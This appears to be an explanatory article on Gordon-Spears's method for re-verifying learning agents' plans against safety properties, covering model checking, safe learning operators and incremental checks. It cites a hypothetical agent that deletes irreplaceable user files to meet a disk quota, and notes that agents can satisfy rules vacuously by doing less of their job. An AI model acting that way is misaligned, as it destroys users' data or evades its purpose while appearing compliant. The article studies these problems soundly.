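# Asimovian adaptive agents: Diana Gordon-Spears's method for re-verifying safety after learning

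## Agents that learn in the field, and how their plans are verified

An Asimovian adaptive agent is a robot or computer program that keeps learning after deployment and, each time it learns something, checks that its behavior still obeys the rules its user has set. The idea comes from Diana F. Gordon's paper *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2000. Gordon worked at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, D.C., and later published as Gordon-Spears and as Spears.

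A designer can give an agent a plan and prove, before the agent starts work, that the plan never leads to certain kinds of bad behavior. But no designer foresees everything an agent will meet, so the agent needs to be able to change its plan in the field. The original proof does not cover the changed plan. One of Gordon's examples is antivirus software that evolves better ways of fighting viruses but must not start behaving like a virus itself. Checking the whole plan again after every change would restore the guarantee, but formal verification is slow and the agent may have to act soon. Gordon wants agents that are adaptive, predictable and timely, and most of the paper is about timeliness.

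Gordon came to the problem from machine learning. The ML Anthology, an online index of papers in the field, lists work by Gordon on reactive plans from 1990 and 1991 and on genetic algorithms from 1993. The idea that a learning step can be proven to preserve a rule first appeared in Gordon's *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (1998), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning.

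### From Asimov's law to testable properties

The name "Asimovian" refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, asked how to build that law into software. They imagined a software agent that is ordered to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. A sensible assistant would have refused or found another way. They argued that before anyone releases autonomous agents into the world, we need a credible and computationally tractable way to make them obey the First Law.

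Weld and Etzioni's own attempt used classical planning, in which a program finds a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a goal. They added two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that no action may make false, even if the user orders it. A "restore" constraint names a condition that the agent should make true again by the end of the plan, unless this conflicts with the user's orders. Before adding an action, the planner checks its effects against every dont-disturb constraint. If deleting a file would violate one, the planner can look for a way to prevent this, such as copying the file to tape first, or it can reject the deletion. This method assumes that the agent knows the whole initial situation and that nothing else changes the world. Weld and Etzioni listed how to relax those assumptions as their most important open question.

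Gordon addresses this call as it applies to agents that learn. The First Law is too general to implement directly, so someone must turn it into specific properties that a program can test, such as "Never delete a user's file." In this literature, a property is a rule that every sequence of actions the plan allows must satisfy. An Asimovian agent is an adaptive agent that can verify, reasonably efficiently, whether user-defined properties still hold after it has adapted. It must either restrict what it learns or repair itself so that these properties hold.

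This definition is less demanding than the name suggests. The user supplies the properties, and how well any list of them captures harm is a separate problem. Gordon's properties also concern only actions and their order, while a dont-disturb constraint concerns the state of the world, such as whether a copy of the file exists on tape. In exchange, Gordon can use a standard automatic method to determine whether a property holds, even when agents act indefinitely, react to one another and change their plans.

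### The cycle of learning and re-verification

Gordon's framework has eight steps, of which the first four happen before deployment:

1. A human designer writes the initial plans, or an evolutionary algorithm breeds them in a simulated environment.
2. Where several agents must coordinate, one of them combines the individual plans into a joint plan.
3. A model checker, a program that searches a plan exhaustively for violations, tests the plan against the properties.
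4. If the test fails, the plan goes back for repair. Otherwise the agents go into the field.
5. An agent changes a plan by learning, either to cope with something unexpected or to fine-tune its behavior.
6. One agent re-forms the joint plan, if there is one to re-form.
7. The same agent re-verifies the result.
8. If re-verification fails, the agent picks a different change or repairs the plan, and the cycle goes on from there.

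Before deployment, the evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate plans, randomly alters the better ones and retains the offspring that perform well. In the field, each agent has a single plan and makes one small change to it at a time, which Gordon considers practical where the environment shifts gradually. The verification results are not specific to evolutionary learning, since other learning methods for plans of this type are likely to consist of the same elementary changes.

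The paper is about steps 6 and 7. Gordon leaves repair to future work. Without a repair method, an agent whose change fails the test can return to its old plan, which passed, and try another change. The agent still satisfies its properties but may fail to adapt.

### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's running example is a planetary mission with a lander and two rovers, similar to Pathfinder, which put a lander and one rover on Mars. A far rover, F, collects samples and data. An intermediary rover, I, takes them from F and carries them to the lander, L, which transmits data to Earth. Each agent has its own plan.

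A plan is a finite-state automaton whose states stand for parts of the agent's task. One or more of these are initial states. In each state the agent may take certain actions, and for every pair of states a transition condition gives the actions that take the agent from one to the other. These conditions can mention other agents' actions, because the agents watch one another or report what they have done. For example, the lander moves from TRANSMITTING to PAUSING when rover I receives and the lander pauses, a condition written as (I-receive ∧ L-pause).

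| Lander's state | Lander's action | Next state if rover I receives | Next state if rover I delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSMITTING | L-transmit | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |
| TRANSMITTING | L-pause | PAUSING | TRANSMITTING |
| RECEIVING | L-receive | TRANSMITTING | RECEIVING |
| PAUSING | L-pause | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |

In the TRANSMITTING state, the lander can choose between two actions. The plan doesn't specify which to take, and the choice might depend on sensor readings. Once all the agents have acted, however, there is exactly one next state. Gordon assumes that plans are deterministic (the same actions in a given state never lead to more than one possible next state) and complete (there is always a next state, whatever the other agents do).

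The agents run indefinitely, so a plan represents a set of infinite action sequences. A sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … belongs to the set if there is a path of states v₀, v₁, v₂, … where v₀ is an initial state and each action xᵢ meets the condition for moving from vᵢ to vᵢ₊₁. A plan S satisfies a property P, written S ⊨ P, when P is true of every sequence in the set. Verification can therefore ignore how an agent chooses among its permitted actions.

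To ask about the mission as a whole, one needs the joint plan. Its states are all the combinations of the individual states. The condition for moving from one combination to another is the conjunction of the individual conditions, so a joint move is possible only when every agent's own plan permits its part of it. F has two states, I has two and L has three, which makes 12 joint states. There are also 12 joint actions, since F and I have two actions each and L has three. One sequence that Gordon gives begins like this:

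| Step | State of F | State of I | State of L | Joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COLLECTING | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING | F-collect, I-receive, L-transmit |
| 2 | DELIVERING | RECEIVING | RECEIVING | F-deliver, I-receive, L-receive |
| 3 | DELIVERING | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING | F-deliver, I-receive, L-transmit |
| 4 | DELIVERING | DELIVERING | RECEIVING | F-deliver, I-deliver, L-receive |
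| 5 | COLLECTING | RECEIVING | RECEIVING | … |

Gordon wants two properties of this mission. P1 is that rover I never delivers while the lander is transmitting, because the lander would then be taking in new data while sending old data to Earth. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, it reads

P1 = □ ¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)

where □ means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". P1 is an Invariance property: a given action, or combination of actions, never happens. P2 is that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives:

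P2 = □ (F-deliver → ◇ L-receive)

where ◇ means "now or at some later step". P2 is a Response property. It has a trigger, F-deliver, and a response, L-receive, and every trigger must have a response after finitely many steps, with no limit on how many.

The steps shown in the table obey both properties. Rover I enters its DELIVERING state on the same step that takes the lander into RECEIVING, where the lander can only receive. P2 guarantees that the lander performs a certain action, but not that the samples arrive. At step 2, for example, the far rover delivers and the lander executes L-receive, which is the response P2 requires, but rover I is still receiving and has handed nothing to the lander.

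### Model checking

One sequence that obeys P1 and P2 does not prove that all sequences do, and Gordon remarks that most readers could not tell whether they do by looking at the three plans. Model checking determines this by searching every accessible state, meaning every state reachable from an initial state. The search always ends because there are finitely many such states. Gordon uses two versions of model checking.

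The search is simple for Invariance properties. P1 fails exactly when some accessible joint state permits the forbidden combination of I-deliver and L-transmit. The checker starts at each initial state and follows every transition. It tests whether each state it visits permits a forbidden action, and marks the state to avoid visiting it again.

A response property such as P2 needs a more elaborate check, because no single action violates it. A violation is an infinite sequence in which the far rover delivers and the lander never receives afterwards. Gordon uses a method from the verification literature that starts by writing the negation of the property as a second automaton, called a Büchi automaton, in which some states are labeled "bad". This automaton accepts any sequence that passes through a bad state infinitely often. For P2, the bad state is the one in which a delivery is still waiting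 for its response. The checker combines it with the joint plan, as if adding one more agent, so any sequence the combined automaton accepts is allowed by the plan and violates P2.

The checker must then determine whether such a sequence exists. The combined automaton is finite, so any infinite path through it must eventually cycle. The property therefore fails exactly when some accessible cycle contains a bad state. The checker looks for such a cycle with two nested searches. The outer search goes through the accessible states, and each time it reaches a bad state, the inner search looks for a path back to that state.

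Gordon's implementation requires the second automaton to be deterministic, but no finite deterministic Büchi automaton can express the negation of a full Response property. An automaton that entered the bad state at each delivery and left it at each receipt would pass through that state infinitely often even when the lander answered every delivery. Gordon therefore uses a weaker First-Response property, which requires a response only to the first trigger in each sequence, and argues that the two versions are equivalent in the paper's experiments.

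Gordon's model checker confirmed that the joint plan for the rovers and the lander satisfies P1 and P2. This is quick with 12 joint states, but n agents with m states each have mⁿ joint states, so the work grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the worst case, the search for an Invariance violation examines every joint action in every joint state. Gordon's larger experiments used three agents with 45 states each and 12 joint actions, which comes to 45³ × 12, or 1,093,500 table entries. A fourth agent of the same size would multiply the number of joint states by 45. Response properties take even more work in the worst case, because the inner search may cover the whole combined automaton once for every bad state.

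Researchers had techniques for compressing such searches, and Gordon cites one system with 10¹²⁰ states that had been model checked. But many of those techniques applied only to certain kinds of system, and few ran without human help. Gordon's speed gains come from using the fact that the plan had passed the same test moments before and had changed in only one place, which none of those techniques did.

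### One plan or several

The amount of work a change causes also depends on whose plan the agent changes. In the simplest case there is one plan, either because there is only one agent or because all the agents follow copies of the same joint plan. When the plan is shared, the agent with the most computing power (the lander, in the example) applies the learning to the joint plan, verifies the result and sends everyone a new copy. The checker therefore examines the same plan that learning changed.

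In the other case, each agent keeps a separate plan and changes it alone. The agents take turns learning. After each change, they send their plans to the lander, which has to rebuild the joint plan before it can verify anything.

Separate plans are also harder to reason about, because an edit that looks harmless in one plan can have effects that appear only when the plans are combined. In Gordon's example, the lander changes the first row of its table so that, after transmitting while rover I receives, it stays in TRANSMITTING instead of moving to RECEIVING. The lander gains no new action and can still reach RECEIVING through PAUSING. But the mission can now reach a joint state that the old plan avoided, with rover I in DELIVERING and the lander in TRANSMITTING. Rover I can only deliver in that state, and the lander is free to transmit, so P1 fails. If both do so, rover I stays in DELIVERING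 for as long as the lander transmits, and the lander stays in TRANSMITTING for as long as rover I delivers. The far rover has already delivered by then, and the lander may never receive again, so P2 fails too.

Other changes need no new check in either case. If the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes L-transmit from its permitted actions, every property that held before still holds.

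## Changes that keep a verified plan safe without a new check

The lander can delete L-transmit without a new check because deleting an action never breaks a property of this kind, whatever the plan. Gordon calls an elementary change to a plan a learning operator. A learning operator is safe for a property P if, whenever a plan S satisfies P (S ⊨ P), the changed plan S′ also satisfies P (S′ ⊨ P). After a safe change, the agent can keep working without re-verification.

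### The learning operators

The operators change only the transitions between a plan's states. Properties concern actions, so a state affects them only through the transitions into and out of it. Four operators are primitive, and the table shows how each could change the lander's plan (∨ means "or").

| Operator | Transition | Condition before | Condition after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition | TRANSMITTING to PAUSING | I-receive ∧ L-pause | no transition |
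| Narrow its condition | TRANSMITTING to TRANSMITTING | I-deliver ∧ (L-transmit ∨ L-pause) | I-deliver ∧ L-transmit |
| Add a transition | RECEIVING to PAUSING | no transition | L-pause |
| Widen its condition | PAUSING to RECEIVING | I-receive ∧ L-pause | I-receive ∧ (L-pause ∨ L-transmit) |

Some changes combine several primitive steps. When the lander deletes L-transmit from the actions it may take in TRANSMITTING, the transition to RECEIVING disappears, because the lander could make that transition only by transmitting. The condition for staying in TRANSMITTING also narrows to I-deliver ∧ L-pause.

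Other operators shift all or part of the condition on the transition from a state v₁ to a state v₂ onto the transition from v₁ to a state v₃. The agent can take the same actions in v₁ as before, but some of them now lead to v₃ instead of v₂. For example, when the lander transmits while rover I receives, it goes from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING. Moving this condition could send it to PAUSING instead. The plan already has a transition from TRANSMITTING to PAUSING, so this move deletes the transition to RECEIVING and widens the condition on the one to PAUSING.

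A move can also create a transition. When the lander and rover I are both receiving, the lander goes to TRANSMITTING next. The plan has no transition from RECEIVING to PAUSING, so the lander would need a new one to go to PAUSING instead. If it went to PAUSING only when the far rover was collecting, the transition to TRANSMITTING would remain with a narrower condition.

Gordon singles out the move in which v₃ is v₁, so the agent stays in the same state. For example, if rover I gets stuck at the lander and cannot meet the far rover, it can replace its transition from DELIVERING to RECEIVING with one that keeps it in DELIVERING whatever the lander does.

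### Why deleting and narrowing are safe

Let L(S) be the set of infinite action sequences that plan S allows, and let S′ be the same plan with one transition deleted. Any path through S′ uses only transitions that S also has, so S allows every sequence that S′ allows:

L(S′) ⊆ L(S)

If S ⊨ P, then P is true of every sequence in L(S). P is therefore true of every sequence in L(S′), so S′ ⊨ P. The same argument applies to narrowing, since any action that meets the narrower condition also meets the old one. These results follow from Gordon's Theorems 1 and 2. They hold for plans of any size and for every property that linear temporal logic can express, including all Invariance and Response properties.

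Adding and widening keep the old sequences but can introduce new ones that nobody has checked. For instance, if the agent adds an accessible transition whose condition includes a forbidden action, it breaks an Invariance property. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, gives the more general theorem that a system keeps every property of another system if and only if its sequences are a subset of the other's. So any change that adds a sequence breaks some property, though it may not be one the user cares about.

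Deleting a transition preserves Response properties, even if the transition lies between a trigger and its response. Gordon raises the worry that the response could then no longer happen, and answers that deletion only removes sequences. Suppose the agent can get from the trigger to the response by two routes, and it deletes a transition on one of them. The sequences that used that route are gone, but those that use the other route remain and still contain the response.

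Suppose instead that there was only one route. The agent had no other way to continue forever after the trigger without responding, because the property would then have been false from the start. So once the route is gone, no infinite sequence continues past that trigger. The property still holds, but only because the plan allows no infinite sequence that could violate it. Performing the trigger anyway causes problems for the agent, as the valve example below shows.

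The guarantee also depends on the fact that rules in linear temporal logic apply to each sequence separately. "The rover can always get back to the lander" is a different kind of rule because it requires that a way back exist, and deleting a transition can remove it.

### Moving a condition

A move begins by deleting or narrowing a transition, which is safe, so any danger comes from the second step. Only an accessible action that satisfies p can break an Invariance property □¬p, so a change that makes no new action accessible cannot break it. An operator that can make a new action accessible has no general guarantee, since the user may have forbidden that action. By Gordon's Theorem 3, an operator is safe for all Invariance properties if and only if it can never make a new state or action accessible. New states count because they may make new actions accessible.

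A move adds no actions in v₁, since it only redirects actions that the agent could already take there. It is therefore safe for every Invariance property if it also meets Gordon's accessibility condition, which requires that, before the change, v₃ is accessible from every initial state from which v₁ is accessible. This is true if the plan already had a transition from v₁ to v₃, or if v₃ is v₁, which means the agent stays put. If the move has to create a transition to a different state, v₃ and the states after it may have been inaccessible before, so safety is no longer guaranteed.

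Plain widening fails the test even though v₃ was already accessible, because it permits actions in v₁ that the agent could not take there before. In the table's example, the lander can now transmit while it is in PAUSING.

Response properties also depend on the order of actions, so a move can break one without making anything new accessible. Gordon's example uses the rule that every a is eventually followed by d, or □(a → ◇d). In the original plan, b leads to STATE2. There, e keeps the agent in STATE2 and a takes it to STATE3, and a d always follows eventually. The agent then deletes the transition to STATE3 and moves its condition, a, to the transition that stays in STATE2. The new plan allows the sequence

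b, a, a, a, …

in which d never comes. The problem doesn't go away if the agent keeps a way out. Suppose that f also led from STATE2 to STATE3, and that the agent moves only a. It can still leave by choosing f, but nothing in the plan stops it from choosing a forever.

Theorem 4 generalizes the example. An operator that can introduce a new sequence ending in an infinite repetition is not guaranteed to preserve Response properties, because the trigger may come before the repetition and the repeated part may contain no response. Every kind of move can introduce such a sequence, so the agent has to check each move, even though a particular one may be harmless.

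### When each agent has its own plan

The results for moves assume that the agent changes the same plan that the checker examines. If the agents keep separate plans, the properties concern the joint plan, where a change to one agent's plan can become a different kind of change.

Let y be the condition on one agent's transition and w the condition on the transition that another agent makes at the same time, so the condition on the joint transition is y ∧ w. If the first agent widens y to y ∨ z, the joint condition becomes

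(y ∧ w) ∨ (z ∧ w)

When one agent widens a condition from y to z and the other agent's condition is w, the joint plan gains a transition if no action met both y and w but some action meets both z and w. In Gordon's example, one agent widens the condition for going from state 1 to state 2 from d to d ∨ b. The other agent can stay in its state 1′ on b but not on d. The joint plan therefore gains a transition from (1, 1′) to (2, 1′), which may be a combination that the agents could never reach before.

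A change that makes an agent stay put is also no longer guaranteed to be safe, because the other agents may move on while it stays. The lander's edit that broke P1 and P2 in the rover example was this type of change, although it made nothing new accessible in the lander's own plan.

Deleting and narrowing remain safe. If the agent narrows y to y ∧ ¬z, the joint condition becomes y ∧ ¬z ∧ w, and any action that meets it also meets y ∧ w. The joint plan can only lose sequences, so nobody needs to rebuild or re-verify it. This saves the most work when there are many agents.

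In the full results below, "safe" means that the property survives every change of that type, and "check" means that this is not guaranteed.

| Change | Invariance, one plan | Response, one plan | Invariance, separate plans | Response, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Narrow a condition | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Delete an action from a state | safe | safe | safe | safe |
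| Add a transition | check | check | check | check |
| Widen a condition | check | check | check | check |
| Add an action to a state | check | check | check | check |
| Move a condition to an existing transition | safe | check | check | check |
| Move a condition so that the agent stays put | safe | check | check | check |
| Move a condition to a new transition to another state | check | check | check | check |

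Gordon considers the Invariance results for moves significant because many important applications need to test only Invariance properties. But these results hold only when there is a single plan.

### Plans that get stuck

The proof for deletion considers only infinite sequences, so it does not cover an agent that runs out of permitted actions and stops after finitely many steps.

For example, an agent that controls a valve might have a plan with two states, CLOSED and OPEN, that starts in CLOSED. The action "open" takes it to OPEN, and "close" takes it back. The rule is that every "open" is eventually followed by "close", and the plan satisfies it because it only allows the sequence open, close, open, close, and so on. Suppose the agent then deletes the transition from OPEN to CLOSED. It can still open the valve, but after that it has no action available. The new plan allows no infinite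 sequences, so L(S′) is empty. Any property is true of every member of an empty set, so the new plan satisfies the rule even though the valve stays open.

Re-verification would not catch this, because the stuck plan has no cycle for the model checker to find. The problem comes from how the method defines a plan satisfying a property. It does not affect invariance properties in practice, because deleting a transition never lets an agent perform a forbidden action that it could not perform before, whether the agent then runs forever or halts.

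Gordon's paper contains two safeguards. She assumes that the learner keeps every plan complete, so that the agent always has a next state, but the valve plan no longer meets this condition. She also requires the learner to check that L(S′) is not empty. She presents this as a check against useless plans, and was still developing efficient ways to do it when she wrote the paper.

Checking for emptiness is not enough by itself. Suppose the valve agent has a third action, "wait", which keeps it in CLOSED. After the same deletion, the plan still allows the sequence wait, wait, wait, …, so L(S′) is not empty. That sequence contains no trigger, so the rule holds again, but the agent can still open the valve and get stuck.

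Keeping the plan complete solves the problem and should take little computation. A deletion changes only the transitions out of one state, so if the plan was complete before, the learner has to check only that state. Dead ends, which are states with no successor, are a known problem in model checking. Katoen states the theorem about subsets only for systems without them. The manual for NuSMV, a model-checking program, warns that they can make specifications vacuously true, and NuSMV's *Check for Transition Relation Totality* tests for them.

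But requiring plans to stay complete leaves an agent fewer safe changes. Suppose the lander deletes its transition from TRANSMITTING to PAUSING, as in the first row of the table of operators. It may still pause in TRANSMITTING, because the plan has a next state for pausing if rover I delivers. If rover I receives instead, the lander has no next state. The agents choose their actions independently, so the lander cannot know in time which action rover I will take. To keep the plan complete, the lander must never pause in TRANSMITTING. In general, deleting or narrowing a transition keeps a plan complete only if it removes an action from a state regardless of what the other agents do, which amounts to deleting the action. Gordon writes that deleting an action always keeps a plan complete, but this is true only if the state has another action left, and the lander's RECEIVING state has only one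 action.

A complete plan can also satisfy a property vacuously. Once the lander has deleted L-transmit, for example, P1 holds because the lander never transmits. That is unavoidable if the transmitter is broken, but an agent that adapts mostly by deleting parts of its plan can end up satisfying its rules by doing less and less of its job. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a finding by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design, and that these passes always point to a real problem. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, reports that commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuous passes, but that the hand-written checks in agent software have no equivalent test.

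## Checking only the part of the plan that learning changed

When an agent adds a transition, widens a condition or makes a move with no guarantee, it has to check the new plan before using it. Gordon's incremental algorithms do this without repeating the whole previous check.

These algorithms differ in accuracy. An algorithm is sound if it never passes a plan that breaks the property, and complete if it never rejects a plan that satisfies the property. All of the algorithms below are sound, but an incomplete one can raise false alarms, which make the agent give up a harmless change.

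### Rebuilding the joint plan

Gordon's program stores a plan as a table with a row for each state and a column for each joint action. Each entry gives the next state, or 0 if there is none. The algorithms assume that learning changes one entry at a time. If the lander changes its next state for when it transmits and rover I receives, that counts as two changes, because the far rover may be either collecting or delivering and each case has its own entry.

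For three agents with 45 states each, the program fills in 1,093,500 entries to build a joint plan from scratch. If one agent changes where action a takes it from state v, this affects only the column for a, and only in the joint states where that agent is in v. The other two agents can each be in any of 45 states, so the program has to update 45² = 2,025 entries, or one in 540.

The work still grows exponentially with the number of agents. If n agents have m states each, one change affects mⁿ⁻¹ entries. For Response properties, the number of affected entries is mⁿ⁻¹ times the number of states in the property's automaton.

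### Restarting the search from the change

The program could now search the whole joint plan again. But a sequence of actions that never uses a changed entry was already allowed before, so any new violation must involve one. For Invariance properties, the restarted search works as follows:

1. Collect the joint states that contain v and that the previous search marked as visited.
2. From each of these, follow only the changed action a, and report a violation if a is forbidden.
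3. If a leads to a state that the previous search visited, stop there, because everything accessible from that state has already passed.
4. Otherwise, search onward from the new state in the usual way.

The shortcut in step 3 does not work for response properties, because a change can violate such a property without making any new state accessible. The program therefore clears all its marks and searches everything the agents can reach after the change.

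The restarted search has the same worst-case running time as a full one, because a single new transition can make most of the plan accessible for the first time.

When agents have separate plans, the restarted search can report violations that can never happen, although Gordon states that it is complete for Invariance properties. Suppose joint states A and B both contain v, and the agents could reach B only by taking the changed action in A. After the change, they can no longer reach B. The search still starts from B because the old marks include it, so it may report a false violation. The same problem can occur with a single plan after deletions, which make states unreachable without triggering a new search to update the marks.

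These errors only make the check too cautious, but a different mistake with the marks could make it unsound. If an agent rejects a change and returns to its old plan, it must also restore the old marks. Otherwise a later search may skip a dangerous state because the search of the rejected plan marked it as visited.

### Testing only the new actions

Widening a condition in a single plan requires even less checking. The agent can take new actions in a state v₁, but they lead to a state v₃ that it could already reach from v₁. For an Invariance property, the program checks whether v₁ was accessible and, if so, whether any of the new actions is forbidden, without needing to search the plan. Weld and Etzioni's planner similarly tests each new action against its constraints.

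Response properties are harder, because a new action may replace a response that the agent used to be forced to give. Let y be the set of actions that the old condition allowed and z the set of new ones. Gordon's test has two cases:

- If every action in y is a response, accept the change only if every action in z is a response and none is a trigger.
- If some action in y is not a response, accept the change if no action in z is a trigger.

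The second case can be shown to be sound by substitution. Let b be an action in y that is not a response. Take any infinite sequence that the new plan allows and replace each new action between v₁ and v₃ with b. The path of states stays the same, so the old plan allowed the resulting sequence, and every trigger in it gets a response. No new action is a trigger, so the replacements removed no triggers. They also added no responses, because b is not a response. The original sequence therefore has those same responses at the same steps, and each of its triggers gets a response.

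In the first case, the program may have replaced the action at the step where the response occurs, but the new action is also a response.

For example, suppose the rovers and the lander share a joint plan, and the lander is in PAUSING while rover I receives. Until now the lander could only pause there and then go to RECEIVING. The proposed change lets it transmit instead, and it still goes to RECEIVING next. Property P2 requires that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. The test accepts the new joint action if the far rover is collecting, because the action is then not a trigger, but rejects it if the far rover is delivering, because it then is one. The rejection is a false alarm, because the lander can only receive once it is in RECEIVING.

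The substitution argument suggests a less cautious test. The old joint action, in which the far rover delivers and the lander pauses, was also a trigger, and its response always followed. A new trigger is therefore safe if y already contains an action that is a trigger but not a response.

The table compares the checks. N is the number of joint states, A the number of joint actions, P the number of states in the property's automaton and B the number of bad states in the combined automaton.

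| Check | Sound | Complete | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search, Invariance | yes | yes | N × A |
| Restarted search, Invariance | yes | for a single plan with up-to-date marks | N × A |
| Test of new actions, Invariance | yes | with up-to-date marks | new actions × forbidden actions |
| Full search, First-Response | yes | yes | (B + 1) × N × P × A |
| Restarted search, First-Response | yes | no | (B + 1) × N × P × A |
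| Test of new actions, Response | yes | no | old actions × responses + new actions × (triggers + responses) |

The restarted search is incomplete for First-Response properties because it may report a violation when a later trigger has no response, even though the property concerns only the first trigger. Such a report is still useful to a user who wants a response to every trigger.

### The experiments

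Gordon ran the algorithms on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation, using three agents with random plans of 25 or 45 states each. She tested five Invariance and five Response properties, with six runs for each, so every time below is an average over 30 runs. All the algorithms received the same plans and the same changes. The plans were dense, meaning that most table entries gave a next state. To make the plans satisfy the property at the start, Gordon put zeros in the columns for forbidden actions or, for Response properties, for triggers.

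In the first experiment, each agent had its own plan, and the program changed one random entry in one of the plans. None of these changes broke a property. The table gives the times in milliseconds for 45 states.

| Property type | Method | Rebuild | Search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Full rebuild, full search | 192.8 | 211.9 | 404.6 |
| Invariance | Partial rebuild, full search | 0.5 | 206.4 | 206.9 |
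| Invariance | Partial rebuild, restarted search | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Response | Full rebuild, full search | 587.5 | 183.4 | 770.9 |
| Response | Partial rebuild, full search | 1.5 | 177.7 | 179.2 |
| Response | Partial rebuild, restarted search | 1.8 | 90.8 | 92.6 |

Using both shortcuts made the check about 350 times faster for Invariance properties but only 8 times faster for Response properties. With 25 states, it was about 150 times faster for Invariance and 13 times faster for Response.

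These totals are sums of the two parts, because several of the totals printed in the paper do not match their parts. For the full Invariance check with 25 states, the parts are 31.6 and 24.9 milliseconds, which add up to 56.5, but the printed total is 340.8. Multiplying the first part by ten gives almost the same total, so the error is probably a misplaced decimal point. With the printed total, the incremental check would be about 900 times faster than the full check at that size, instead of about 150.

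In the second experiment, the agents shared a joint plan, and the program widened a randomly chosen condition in it. Times are in seconds.

| Property type | Check | 25 states | 45 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Full search | 0.0235 | 0.2051 |
| Invariance | Restarted search | 0.000002 | 0.000003 |
| Invariance | Test of new actions | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| Response | Full search | 96.61 | 2,870.78 |
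| Response | Restarted search | 94.66 | 2,423.55 |
| Response | Test of new actions | 0.000007 | 0.000006 |

For Invariance properties, testing only the new actions was about 100,000 times faster than a full search with 45 states, while checking the same property. The restarted search was almost as fast, because widening leads to a state the previous search had already visited, so the new search can stop there.

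For Response properties, the restarted search took only 2% less time than its full version with 25 states and 16% less with 45. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 1% level, but the differences were significant in every other comparison between an incremental algorithm and its full version.

The fast Response test took only microseconds, but it rejected 22 of the 30 changes at each size. Gordon reports that 33% of its answers (10 runs) were false alarms with 25 states and 50% (15 runs) with 45, so about half of the rejections at the smaller size and two thirds at the larger were mistaken. These rates may not apply to realistic plans, because the test plans contained no triggers before the change and so satisfied their Response properties only vacuously.

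Gordon argues that the test's speed makes up for much of this, since an agent can test a long series of changes in the time one full search takes. This works if the agent can use a different change instead, but the test rejects every widening that adds a trigger, so an agent that needs a new trigger will never get one this way. Gordon suggests running a search whenever the fast test rejects a change, which removes the false alarms but makes those cases slow again.

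### The half-billion-fold speedup

The paper claims that incremental re-verification can be half a billion times faster than a full check. This figure comes from the 45-state Response results, where the full check took 2,870.78 seconds and the incremental test took 0.000006, a ratio of about 480 million. The two programs did different jobs, however. The incremental test only accepts or rejects a change, while the full check also listed every violation it could find, an average of 12,553 per run.

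The full check was slow because it started a new nested search from every bad state. It took about 0.23 seconds per violation with 45 states and 0.027 seconds with 25. That is about as long as it took to search the whole plan once in the first experiment, which had no violations (0.18 seconds with 45 states and 0.024 seconds with 25).

The standard form of this algorithm, given by Courcoubetis, Vardi and colleagues in *Memory Efficient Algorithms for the Verification of Temporal Properties*, does not have that problem. It first lists the accessible bad states in the order the outer search finishes with them. A second search then starts from each in turn but never clears its marks, so it skips any state it has already visited. *Comparison of Algorithms for Checking Emptiness on Büchi Automata* (Gaiser and Schwoon, 2009) confirms that each of the two searches visits a state at most once, which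 makes the running time linear in the size of the automaton.

The order of the nested searches determines whether the program can keep its marks from one search to the next. Suppose bad state A leads to bad state B, B leads to C, and C leads back to B. A search from A marks B and C as visited without finding a path back to A. If the program kept those marks, the search from B would skip C and miss the cycle. The standard algorithm starts with B, because the outer search finishes with B first. Gordon's version starts a nested search as soon as it reaches a bad state, so it starts with A and has to clear its marks between nested searches. Gordon chose this order partly because it is efficient when the program stops at the first violation, but in these experiments the program did not stop there.

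A First-Response property does not need the nested search. Once its automaton leaves the bad state, it never returns, so no cycle contains both bad states and other states. Gaiser and Schwoon note that a single search is enough for such automata.

A full check that only had to accept or reject the change could therefore have taken about 0.77 seconds including the rebuild, as it did in the first experiment. The fast test would then be about 130,000 times faster, or somewhat more if triggers make additional states accessible. That speedup is thousands of times smaller than the one in the paper.

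### An incremental checker for software edits

Sokolsky and Smolka presented the first incremental model checker they knew of in *Incremental Model Checking in the Modal Mu-Calculus* (1994). They built it for designers of concurrent systems who want to recheck a design after a small edit. After the first check, the program keeps a record of which parts of the property are true in each state. When the designer inserts or deletes transitions, the program updates the records that the edit directly affects, then those that depend on them, and so on until no more records change.

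Cycles make this difficult because, when the records around a cycle depend only on one another, marking them all true or all false may be consistent, though only one is correct. The program provisionally picks an answer, works out the consequences and undoes any choice that turns out to be wrong.

Sokolsky and Smolka tested the program on a scheduler made of a ring of identical processes. With ten processes, a full check took 18.65 seconds. They then removed the transition that starts the scheduler, which caused a deadlock, and the incremental check found the deadlock in 0.01 seconds. It took the same time for every ring size from two to ten processes. They also constructed an example in which an edit affected the whole system, and the recheck took about 75% longer than the first check.

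They proved that if an incremental algorithm keeps no global information between updates, the time it takes to recheck a plan can't be bounded by the size of the edit alone. As with Gordon's restarted search, this is because one new transition can make any number of states accessible.

Sokolsky and Smolka's checker always gives the same answer as a full check, so it raises no false alarms, and it can process many changes at once. Gordon's algorithms handle one table entry at a time. Adding an action to a state may change several entries, and the paper leaves open whether the agent should then run the algorithms repeatedly or do a full check.

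Gordon objects that the earlier checker assumes a single system and so does not cover agents with separate plans, where one agent's change alters the joint plan. But the checker accepts a set of changes, so a program could in principle find all the affected joint entries, as Gordon's does, and pass them to the checker. Gordon does not compare the two methods experimentally, and reports speedups only relative to a full check.

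## What the method does not cover, and rechecking neural networks

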